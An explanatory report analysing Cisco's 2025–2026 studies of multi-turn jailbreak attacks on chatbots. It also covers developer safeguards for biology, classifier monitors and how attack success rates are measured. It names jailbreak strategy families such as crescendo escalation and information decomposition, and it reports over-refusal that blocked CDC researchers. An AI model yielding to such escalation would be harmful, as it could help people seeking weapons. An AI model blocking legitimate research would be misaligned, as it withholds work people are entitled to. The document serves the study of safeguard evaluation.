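# Multi-turn conversational attacks in Cisco's July 2026 chatbot biosecurity study

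## How chatbots are meant to withhold dangerous biology

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at Cisco, the American networking company, had bypassed the safeguards that should stop three leading chatbots from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relays the Journal's story, reports that the chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and that the researchers needed no more than five turns of conversation. Amy Chang, who heads Cisco's research on AI threats and security, said that no model is completely safe from a sufficiently persistent user.

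Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to write a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The training text includes a great deal of biology, most of it useful to students, doctors and laboratories. Developers therefore leave much of that knowledge in the model and try to control what comes out, using one layer of protection inside the model and another around it.

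### Refusal and classifiers

The inner layer is refusal, in which the model declines to answer. The developer trains the model on many examples of requests it should turn down, until it is likely to decline any request that resembles them. No code in the model forbids a particular topic. The developer has to test the model to find out how far its tendency to refuse extends to unfamiliar requests.

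OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model released in August 2025, lists two rules for biology. The model must refuse every request for help with weaponization, and it must never give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and hostile uses. Older training, which taught models either to help fully or to refuse outright, did not suit the second rule well, and OpenAI found it brittle when users hid the purpose of a request. OpenAI replaced it with a method called safe completions, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy. For a dual-use question, that may be a general explanation without actionable detail.

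OpenAI tested the result on prompts from red teamers, people a developer recruits to attack its own system. These red teamers had doctorates relevant to biosafety. GPT-5's reasoning version replied safely to 92.1% of the prompts, compared with 82.9% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI was relying on the outer layer for the remaining 8%. The prompts were deliberately hard, so that figure doesn't show how often the model would reply unsafely in ordinary use.

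That outer layer consists of classifiers, separate models that label text as allowed or forbidden and can block it. OpenAI put two in sequence around GPT-5. A small, fast one checks whether the text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model, the monitor, assigns the reply to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats, which determines whether the user may see it. This system covers all traffic to the reasoning models and checks the user's message, calls to outside tools and the finished answer.

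Classifiers can miss dangerous text or flag harmless text. On examples that OpenAI picked for difficulty, some of which had fooled an earlier version, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous text, but only 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted this imbalance because it preferred blocking some harmless conversations to missing harmful ones. The drawback is over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests.

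By July 2026, OpenAI had added another check. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three models in that family, Sol and Terra, run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer until a second check clears it. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological test cases. The earlier 83.8% figure came from a different set of examples, so the increase is not a measured improvement.

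An outside test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, gives some idea of how much the outer layer matters. SecureBio tried GPT-5.6 Sol before release on a mix of benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best performers on the same test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, with both layers active. OpenAI states that the biological content filters were off during the assessment, so the 66% probably reflects training alone, and a user of the finished product would have met more resistance. OpenAI's own prompts gave a much higher figure for training alone, with 94.3% safe replies in the most severe category. Different prompts must explain part of that gap, and the scoring probably does too, since a vague but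 harmless answer can count as safe without being a refusal.

A jailbreak is any input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards should withhold. It may be a single message or a series of messages in a conversation.

### What a model sees in a conversation

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. The model keeps nothing between turns, so each time the user writes, the service sends it the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and the model writes the next reply. This is why someone who has been asking about bread can type "and at what temperature?" and get a sensible answer. OpenAI also relies on this when it tests a model before release. It takes recorded ChatGPT conversations, removes the last reply, and has the new model write that reply from everything that came before.

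Safeguards may not take the whole conversation into account. The model has access to all of it when responding, but it learned to refuse from examples. If most of those were single, plainly worded requests, refusals depend mainly on the wording of the latest message. The model may therefore answer an ordinary-looking message regardless of what the earlier messages add up to.

Classifiers can have this limit by design. A filter has to run on every message without a noticeable delay, and reading one message takes less computation than rereading a long conversation each time. OpenAI describes the GPT-5 monitor as judging "a particular generated response" but does not specify how much of the earlier conversation the monitor also reads.

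A per-message safeguard is a refusal or filter that judges the latest message or reply largely by itself. A multi-turn attack can exploit this by seeking forbidden content over several turns and adapting to each reply. Developers know about the problem, and some now run conversation-level safeguards, which judge the latest exchange together with everything before it. OpenAI also has automated systems that search for patterns "that would not be clear from any single moment".

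### Why biology gets extra protection

Much of the knowledge needed to design a vaccine, such as how a pathogen spreads, would also help someone design a weapon. OpenAI's threat list for GPT-5 reflects this overlap, ranging from general scientific explanations to help with weaponization, which the company judges to have hardly any legitimate use. The hard cases lie in between, where laboratory assistance would speed up both vaccine and weapons programmes.

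Developers have erred on both sides of that line. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such errors, while still barring dual-use work in fields like virology and toxicology. A month later the company announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

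By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses fewer benign biology questions than GPT-5.4 but gives safe replies to riskier ones less often. GPT-5.4 answered 69.6% of benign questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9%. The share of safe replies fell from 96.1% to 94.3% in the most severe category and from 95.5% to 91.1% on dual-use questions. These results are for the models without classifiers. OpenAI also runs a programme that gives vetted organisations some dual-use help that the public product doesn't.

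The safeguards a model gets depend on how capable its developer thinks it is. OpenAI judges this under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It counts as Critical, the level above, if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without human intervention. The Decoder explained when the framework came out that a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to release the model.

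The High level concerns uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other sources. OpenAI cannot measure uplift directly, so it gave GPT-5.6 four tests of laboratory know-how, on the theory that difficulty with hands-on troubleshooting holds novices back, and compared the scores with those of human experts. Sol scored 55.5% on a set of 350 virology questions, above the threshold of 31%, which was set near the 80th percentile of experts. It scored 43.5% on a test of repairing published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. The GPT-5.6 family met three of the four thresholds, and none of the three for Critical. OpenAI decided to treat the models as High as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change that decision.

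OpenAI had used the same reasoning since July 2025, when it gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It had no definitive evidence then that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, wrote that by 2025 "the risk is very real", though he granted that models might once have offered only what a search engine could find (Fortune, 2025).

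A High rating describes what a model could do without its safeguards. The rating is the reason for adding them, but it does not measure whether they work.

Press accounts of the July story disagree about OpenAI's biology risk ratings. The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 High. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's documents support The Next Web's account and show no downgrade. The company treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in August 2025. In November, it wrote in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology. OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating in July 2026 and kept it for the versions it put into ChatGPT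 that August.

The Journal may have learned of an internal decision that never reached these documents, or of one that applied only to some versions. The ratings did leave out some versions. In August 2025 OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 but not the fast version that handled most questions. In May 2026 it described GPT-5.5 Instant as the first of its fast "Instant" models to be rated High, which is hard to reconcile with the November addendum, which also covers an Instant model and makes no such distinction. Someone using ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 could well have been talking to a model that the rating didn't cover.

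### Counting successful attacks

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts they judged to have obtained the forbidden content. If a team judges that 3 of its 50 attempts on a chatbot succeeded, the rate is 6%. With so few attempts, this figure is rough, because a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17% could plausibly produce it.

The success rate also depends on what the testers divide by. If each of those 50 attempts ran for five turns, the chatbot answered 250 messages, so the 3 successes are 6% of attempts but 1.2% of messages. If the 50 attempts were five tries at each of ten forbidden goals, and the successes fell on three different goals, the team reached 30% of its goals. In one set of tests on GPT-5.6, OpenAI divided by the number of queries to the model under attack, but the choice matters less there because the attacker controlled only a single message.

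The success rate of attacks can depend on whether testers target the model alone or the model with its monitor. On a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons content from GPT-5's reasoning version, and 277 (0.98%) succeeded against the model alone. OpenAI then examined 60 of those successes and judged that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were scoring errors.

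The success rate in a jailbreak test also depends on what counts as success. In a separate exercise, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours testing the same model and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Most contained some forbidden material, but OpenAI considered only 3 specific and actionable enough to be useful in practice to a weapon-maker.

### Cisco's position

The Next Web reported that Cisco's attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88% across 15 models. Chang's research team, which produced these rates, has a commercial interest in the subject because it works for a company that sells AI security under the name AI Defense. A finding that built-in safeguards fail in conversation gives customers a reason to buy that product. Chang and Varakantam (2026) write in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that AI Defense attacks a customer's AI system to find its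 weaknesses and also supplies guardrails for it. One mode uses the target's replies to refine the next attack, much as a multi-turn attack does.

In the same November 2026 post, Cisco announced that AI Defense would use an Anthropic model to help plan its attacks, which gives Cisco a business tie to one of the developers it had tested. OpenAI grades safeguards on a product it sells. Both interests are good reasons to ask how the testers chose their attacks and what they counted as a success, though neither makes a measurement wrong.

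## Up to 2025: tests of one prompt, and the first tests of whole conversations

Cisco's range of 8% to 88% comes from attacks that ran over several turns. For most of the short history of chatbot safety, testers usually relied on single-turn tests, which send a model one prompt and judge its reply. They had practical reasons for this. Each test needs only one reply, so a team can run thousands of prompts, and the grader, whether a person or a program, has only one text to read each time. Every model receives the same prompts, so another team can repeat the test and compare the scores. In a conversation, the attacker's second message depends on the model's first reply, so no two models face quite the same test.

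### Benchmarks built from single prompts

Early testers did not agree on a method even for single prompts. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and judged the results impossible to compare. They also thought that developers relied too much on people attacking models by hand, which is too slow to cover everything a model might be asked. Their benchmark lists 510 harmful behaviours, from harassment and cybercrime to chemical and biological weapons. They ran 18 automated methods of attack on 33 models and found none that worked well against all of them. For each behaviour they defined the attack success rate as

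$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where *y* is the harmful behaviour, *x*ᵢ is one of *N* prompts designed to produce it, and *f*_T(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, cut off after *T* tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes). The classifier *c* returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Small choices here matter a good deal. With an older scoring method, changing *T* alone could move the success rate by up to 30%, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512. They also found that many earlier classifiers stumbled on awkward cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies. The formula has no term for anything said earlier in a conversation.

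MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks for AI, built a larger test with the same design. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazard categories, including indiscriminate weapons. The benchmark has over 43,000 prompts, according to *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's later study of closed models. A group of specialised models judges the replies, people check a small share of the judgments, and the chatbot gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons keeps some prompts hidden, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

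Ghosh and colleagues wrote that judging one prompt and one reply lets them assess immediate hazards precisely but misses hazards that emerge over a longer dialogue. They left those to future versions of the benchmark. The developers of its 2024 predecessor had already listed problems that could give users a false sense of safety, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025).

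Other critics doubted that safety scores measured safety. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose with capability and with the computing used in training. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper, reported a high correlation for around half of the benchmarks. A better score on one of these may show only that the developer has built a more capable model. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

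Conley and Chang use this finding to argue against single-turn tests, but it only partly supports that argument. By their own summary, resistance to fixed attacks tracked capability closely, while resistance to attacks that adapt to the model tracked it much less closely. An adaptive attack can still consist of a single message, because a program can revise a prompt many times before it finds one that works. The finding therefore counts against fixed lists of prompts more than against single-turn tests in general.

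### Early signs that conversations differ

By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's account of the Wall Street Journal story. The account gives no success rates for these tests, so we can't tell how large the effect was. It also says that in 2025, employees predicted the models could become good enough to give meaningful help to someone with little training in biology.

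*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), published by Amazon researchers in April 2025, measured other kinds of harm. One model held five-turn conversations with six others, in seven languages and on topics such as self-injury, misinformation and dangerous devices. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether the replies were safe. In English, 21% of conversations had produced an unsafe reply by the end of the first turn and 36% by the end of the fifth. The paper's headline figure, that models are 71% more vulnerable after five turns, is the relative rise from 21% to 36%. That figure excludes the two smallest models because their safety was so poor.

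The measure is cumulative: once a conversation produces an unsafe reply, it counts as a success for the attacker from then on, so the rate can only stay level or rise. Most of the rise came early. In relative terms, the rate rose by 30% to 40% between the first and second turns and by only 5% to 7% between the fourth and fifth. If every turn had carried the same 21% risk as the first, about 69% of the conversations would have produced an unsafe reply by the end. The actual figure was 36%, which suggests that the attacker gained from having more chances rather than from the models growing steadily weaker.

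In *SafeDialBench* (2025), an early benchmark of whole dialogues, safety scores instead held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since a cumulative rate tends to rise fastest at the start, when most conversations have not yet gone wrong.

In the Amazon tests, the attacker rarely succeeded if the model refused at the first turn. The attacker succeeded in 7% of those conversations, compared with 55% of all conversations across models and languages. Singhania and colleagues point out that the refusal stays in the conversation, which makes the conversation harder to steer towards an unsafe reply. They suspect that developers' safety training consists mainly of short conversations in English. They had no access to the training data, but their results in other languages fit the idea. In Japanese, the attacker had succeeded in 62%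 of conversations after five turns.

The choice of judge changed these success rates more than the length of the conversation did. When the researchers replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, the rates were four to five times lower. The researchers then read a selection of conversations themselves and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many unsafe replies.

### Cisco's test of eight open-weight models

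In November 2025 Cisco reported a much wider gap between single prompts and conversations. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Closed models are available only through their makers' services.

For the single-turn part, the team sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from a private Cisco database. For the multi-turn part, it chose 96 forbidden goals, in areas such as data theft and misinformation, and five general strategies for pursuing them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacker's messages, adapted them to each reply, and also judged whether the attack had reached its goal. The paper reports 499 conversations, averaging five to ten turns.

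| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

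The average success rate rose from 13% with single prompts to 64% in conversation. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, and Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* repeated that range, but in the paper's own figures the conversation rates are 1.7 to 8.5 times the single-prompt rates. Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy, since the five strategies differed by no more than about 15 percentage points on any one model, while the models differed by at least 56 points under any one strategy.

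In the Euronews article *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed*, Desmarais wrote that AI systems "forget" their safety measures as a conversation gets longer. The word is misleading, because the model receives the whole conversation again at every turn. The article also described the tested models as the ones behind popular chatbots, but ChatGPT does not run on GPT-OSS-20b, and Gemini does not run on Gemma.

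Some of the gap must come from persistence alone, because an attacker gets five to ten tries in a conversation and only one in a single-turn attack. If each try had an independent 13% chance of success, five tries would succeed about 50% of the time and ten about 75%, and Cisco's 64% falls between the two. Real tries are not independent, however. If they were, Gemma would have failed at least 56% of the time by the same arithmetic, but it failed 26%. The averages alone are not enough to tell whether a conversation weakens a model more than the same number of separate attempts would. Sending each single prompt several times would help to settle this, and Chang and colleagues list it as future work. The two parts of the study also used different sets of harmful requests, which may account for some of the gap.

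It is unclear how many attempts the multi-turn percentages are based on. The paper reports a total of 499 conversations for all eight models, or about 62 each, which is too few to produce the rates it reports. A rate of 92.78% requires at least 97 attempts, and the eight rates together require more than 800. The 499 may be the count for each model, since it is close to the 480 that 96 goals and five strategies would produce. Or the team may have scored several attacks within one conversation, as Conley and Chang did in 2026. Even 62 conversations per model would be enough to distinguish Mistral's result from Google's, but not to rank Meta's model against Alibaba's.

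Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 Turbo was both attacker and judge. A model that misunderstands a forbidden goal when it attacks will probably misunderstand it again when it scores. Chang and colleagues argue that using one model for both roles made the assessment objective, but it may only have made it uniform. They acknowledge in a disclaimer that there may be false positives and false negatives, and that repeating the tests might give different results. Given the Amazon team's experience with two judges, the large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

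### The explanation by developers' priorities

Chang and colleagues attribute those differences to Meta, Mistral and Alibaba putting capability first and leaving safeguards to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI built more safeguards in. They inferred this from the companies' documents. Meta tells developers who use its models that they are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms.

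The ranking gives this some support. By the team's reading, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not address safety or security in their technical reports, and attacks on their models succeeded 80% to 93% of the time. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had described steps to stop people retraining their models for malicious purposes, and attacks on their models succeeded 26% to 54% of the time. But Meta had also described such steps, and its model was the second most vulnerable of the eight.

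Much of the argument rests on Google's Gemma, which the paper presents as the product of a strong focus on safety. The small gap between Gemma's scores on single prompts and on whole conversations impressed the team. The gap is small partly because Gemma did badly on single prompts. Its single-prompt rate of 15.33% is above the average and more than twice that of Microsoft's or OpenAI's model, and careful safety training should have lowered that rate as well.

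Gemma was also very small, with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the Llama model has 70 billion. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation, or know too little to give an answer the judge would count. Chang and colleagues leave the effect of size to future research.

Other studies found no simple effect of size. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's robustness to attack did not depend on its size. Singhania and colleagues tested four Llama models. After five turns in English, the attacker had succeeded in 59% of conversations with the 1-billion-parameter version, 41% with the 3-billion, 27% with the 8-billion and 41% with the 70-billion. The smallest model did worst, so being small does not in itself protect a model. These figures also fit poorly with Cisco's explanation, because all four models came from Meta, yet the attacker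 succeeded more than twice as often against the 1-billion version as against the 8-billion.

Cisco tested only one model per developer, so it could not separate the effect of a company's priorities from that of the model's size, age or training. Priorities may well matter, but leaving safeguards to others cannot fully explain the variation, because the fifteen closed models that Cisco tested in 2026 varied even more widely.

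### When one prompt was enough

A month before Cisco's paper appeared, NBC News showed that an attacker may not need a conversation. *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that NBC used one jailbreak prompt to get instructions for making explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents from four OpenAI models. Two were closed (o4-mini and GPT-5-mini) and two were open-weight (GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b). NBC found that the models "consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests".

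GPT-OSS-20b was also one of the eight models in Cisco's study, where single prompts succeeded 6.35% of the time. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, it refused 96% to 98% of the time. These results are compatible with NBC's because a success rate is an average over many prompts, most of which fail, and an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. A model with a low attack success rate on a single-turn test may therefore still fail seriously in a single turn.

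## May 2026: Cisco's test of fifteen closed models

Six months after its open-weight study, Cisco tried the same approach on closed models, including versions of the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Conley and Chang published the results on 27 May 2026. They tested five models from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, one from Google and two versions of xAI's Grok. Conversational attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against the most resistant model and 88.30% of the time against the least resistant. The 88% in The Next Web's July headline about bioweapon queries comes from this study. However, the tests covered many kinds of forbidden content, and Conley and Chang discuss no separate result for biological weapons.

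Every model received the same 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. Conley and Chang also counted 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. They sorted the attacks into five strategy families: role-play and persona adoption, contextual ambiguity and misdirection, refusal reframe and redirection, information decomposition and reassembly, and crescendo or incremental escalation. Cisco had used the same five in 2025, but this time its researchers did not name the model that wrote the attacks or the one that judged them.

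### Different rankings for prompts and conversations

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
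| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.64% | 16.20% | +12.56 |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 13.53% | +10 to +11 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% to 3.6% | 13.36% | +10 to +11 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.6% | 12.97% | about +10 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Nano | about 9.6% | 12.61% | about +3 |
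| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Mini | about 9.6% | 12.18% | about +3 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the table gives the range for the whole Claude family. The rates marked "about" come from Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard, a public ranking. Ortiz (2026), in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, dates its launch to 23 March. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained at the launch that a model's score is the simple average of its resistance to single prompts and in conversation. The scores that Shvartsman listed for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 in *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard* match the rates in the May study, so the leaderboard and the study evidently share data, and the missing single-turn rates can be calculated by subtraction.

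Attackers succeeded more than half the time against only two of the fifteen models. The median success rate was 16.20%, and eight models fell between 8% and 16%. The average rate rose from roughly 19% on single prompts to 28% in conversation, whereas for the open-weight models of 2025 it had risen from 13% to 64%. Closed models as a group seem to have held up better, though the comparison is loose because Cisco may have changed its attacker or its judge between the two tests.

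Conley and Chang argue mainly that a single-turn score does not reliably show how a model will behave in conversation. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest single-turn rates in the study, yet nine other models did better in conversation. Nova 2 Lite failed a third of the single prompts but had the best multi-turn result. The two sets of rates were still related, with a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. All five Claude models did fairly well on both.

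For several models, repeated tries alone would be enough to produce the higher success rate of multi-turn attacks. If each attack amounted to five independent tries at the single-turn rate, attackers would succeed 10.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 16.9% against Opus 4.6, 21.6% against GPT-5.2 and 87.6% against Grok without reasoning. The measured rates are all within two points of those figures. Attackers succeeded about 10 points more often than this calculation predicts against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and much less often against Grok with reasoning, the two small GPT-5.4 models and all of Amazon's models. The match may be partly luck, because Conley and Chang do not report how many turns an attack lasted, and they classify the single prompts and the attacks by different lists of topics. Still, the word "collapse" in their subtitle describes Gemini 3 Pro's results better than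 Claude's.

The oddest result, which the researchers do not explain, is that all three Amazon models failed single prompts more often than they failed in conversation. Nova 2 Lite did so more than three times as often, and the other two a little over twice as often. CSO Online's *AI models more vulnerable than claimed when faced with iterative attacks* (2026) incorrectly reported a ratio above three for all three models. The choice of content may partly explain the result. Single-turn attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a model that is permissive about profanity would do badly on such prompts without being easy to manipulate over several turns.

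Model size may also matter, as it may have for Google's tiny Gemma in 2025. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano had about half the multi-turn rate of the full GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 had a slightly higher rate than the larger Opus 4.5.

In a blog post on the study, Cisco repeated its 2025 explanation that models with a wide gap between the two tests tend to come from developers whose public statements stress capability. Cybersecurity Dive called this one of the most significant findings. The full report contains no such analysis, and its figures fit the explanation poorly. OpenAI made both GPT-5.4, which had a gap of 22 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a gap of about 3. The blog post also says all leading models share the weakness, whether their developers put safety or capability first, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. None of the five companies immediately answered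 Cybersecurity Dive's requests for comment.

A later test by the research organisation FAR.AI gives stronger evidence of a difference between companies. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make newer models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave reliable help for under $300. Google's and xAI's models were also the two most vulnerable to conversational attacks in Cisco's study.

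### Grok's reasoning setting

The two Grok entries in the table are the same model with reasoning turned on and off. Turning on reasoning, which makes the model write out intermediate working before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47% and that of single-turn attacks from 34.15% to 23.98%. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* wrongly reported that reasoning had made Grok more vulnerable.

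This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model, the attacks and the scoring stayed the same. The effect is also far too big to be noise, even with the widest margin of error the data could justify, about 12 points either way.

This result comes from only one model, though, and Conley and Chang suggest no mechanism. Grok with reasoning was still the third most vulnerable of the fifteen, so reasoning alone does not make a model safe. They also specify the reasoning setting only for Grok. Several other models in the study can run with more or less reasoning, and if a setting can halve Grok's rate, it could also have shifted GPT-5.4's. Some of the differences between companies may therefore be due to settings.

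Reasoning makes a model slower and more expensive to run, so a business that builds a product on Grok has a commercial reason to turn it off, and its customers would not know. Cisco knew of no public benchmark or safety report that showed an effect this large, and it asked developers to document how such settings change a model's safety. Developers could easily do this, and the evidence supports this request more strongly than any of the three formal recommendations.

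### What counted as an attack

The study has 4.8 attacks per conversation, and Conley and Chang do not explain how one conversation can contain several attacks. They describe an attack as an attempt in which the attacker "can adapt across turns", so an attack cannot be a single turn. But they also write that each "attacker-response" record in the data has a success label, and such a record sounds like a single turn.

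A "conversation" in the 2026 study may instead be a forbidden goal, and an "attack" one strategy's attempt to reach it. In 2025, Chang and colleagues pursued 96 forbidden goals with five strategies each, which would make 480 attacks on a model. The 2026 study has similar counts, with about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model, and most topics have five attacks per model. If this reading is right, the five attempts at each goal may have been separate chats that had only the goal in common.

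Under this definition, the percentages are shares of attacks, not of conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% is 52 successes in 466 attacks. Those successes could have come from as few as 11 of the 97 conversations, if nearly every attack in them worked, or from as many as 52. An attacker who went through all the attacks in a conversation would therefore have got something forbidden in between 11% and 54% of conversations. That share matters more than the share of attacks to somebody deciding whether to trust the model, but Conley and Chang do not give it in their text.

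This is a common problem in the field. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and compare rates that count different things. One paper they examined reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each goal and the older one had one. They then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older Meta model. When they tried each request 50 times at a setting that makes replies more random, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in another team's tests on that model had reached 88%.

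### How precise the rates are

Conley and Chang give each rate a margin of error. They use the standard formula for the half-width of a 95% confidence interval,

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the measured success rate and *n* the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5 in conversation, *p* is 0.1116 and *n* is about 466, so *h* is 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The true rate would probably lie between 8.3% and 14.0%.

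The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, like coin tosses, but attacks within one conversation probably are not. If a model has already complied with an earlier attack on a goal, the next attack on that goal is more likely to work. If the model treats the goal as clearly off limits, all the attacks on it will tend to fail. If five attacks always succeed or fail together, running all five gives no more information than running one.

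In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test for language models with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats every answer as independent. On another reading test, with fewer questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models that accounts for related answers by resampling them in whole groups instead of one at a time.

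The usual correction comes from survey research, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives it in the form that the statistician Leslie Kish devised:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

Here *m* is the average size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always agree. The margin of error scales with the square root of this "design effect". With 4.8 attacks per conversation, Claude Opus 4.5's margin is 2.9 points if *ρ* is 0, 4.9 if *ρ* is 0.5, and 6.3 if *ρ* is 1. In that last case, the 466 attempts per model are equivalent to 97 independent ones, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%.

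Nobody outside Cisco can work out *ρ* from the published totals. Conley and Chang warn that their margins may be too narrow because the formula works badly for small samples, but they do not mention the grouping.

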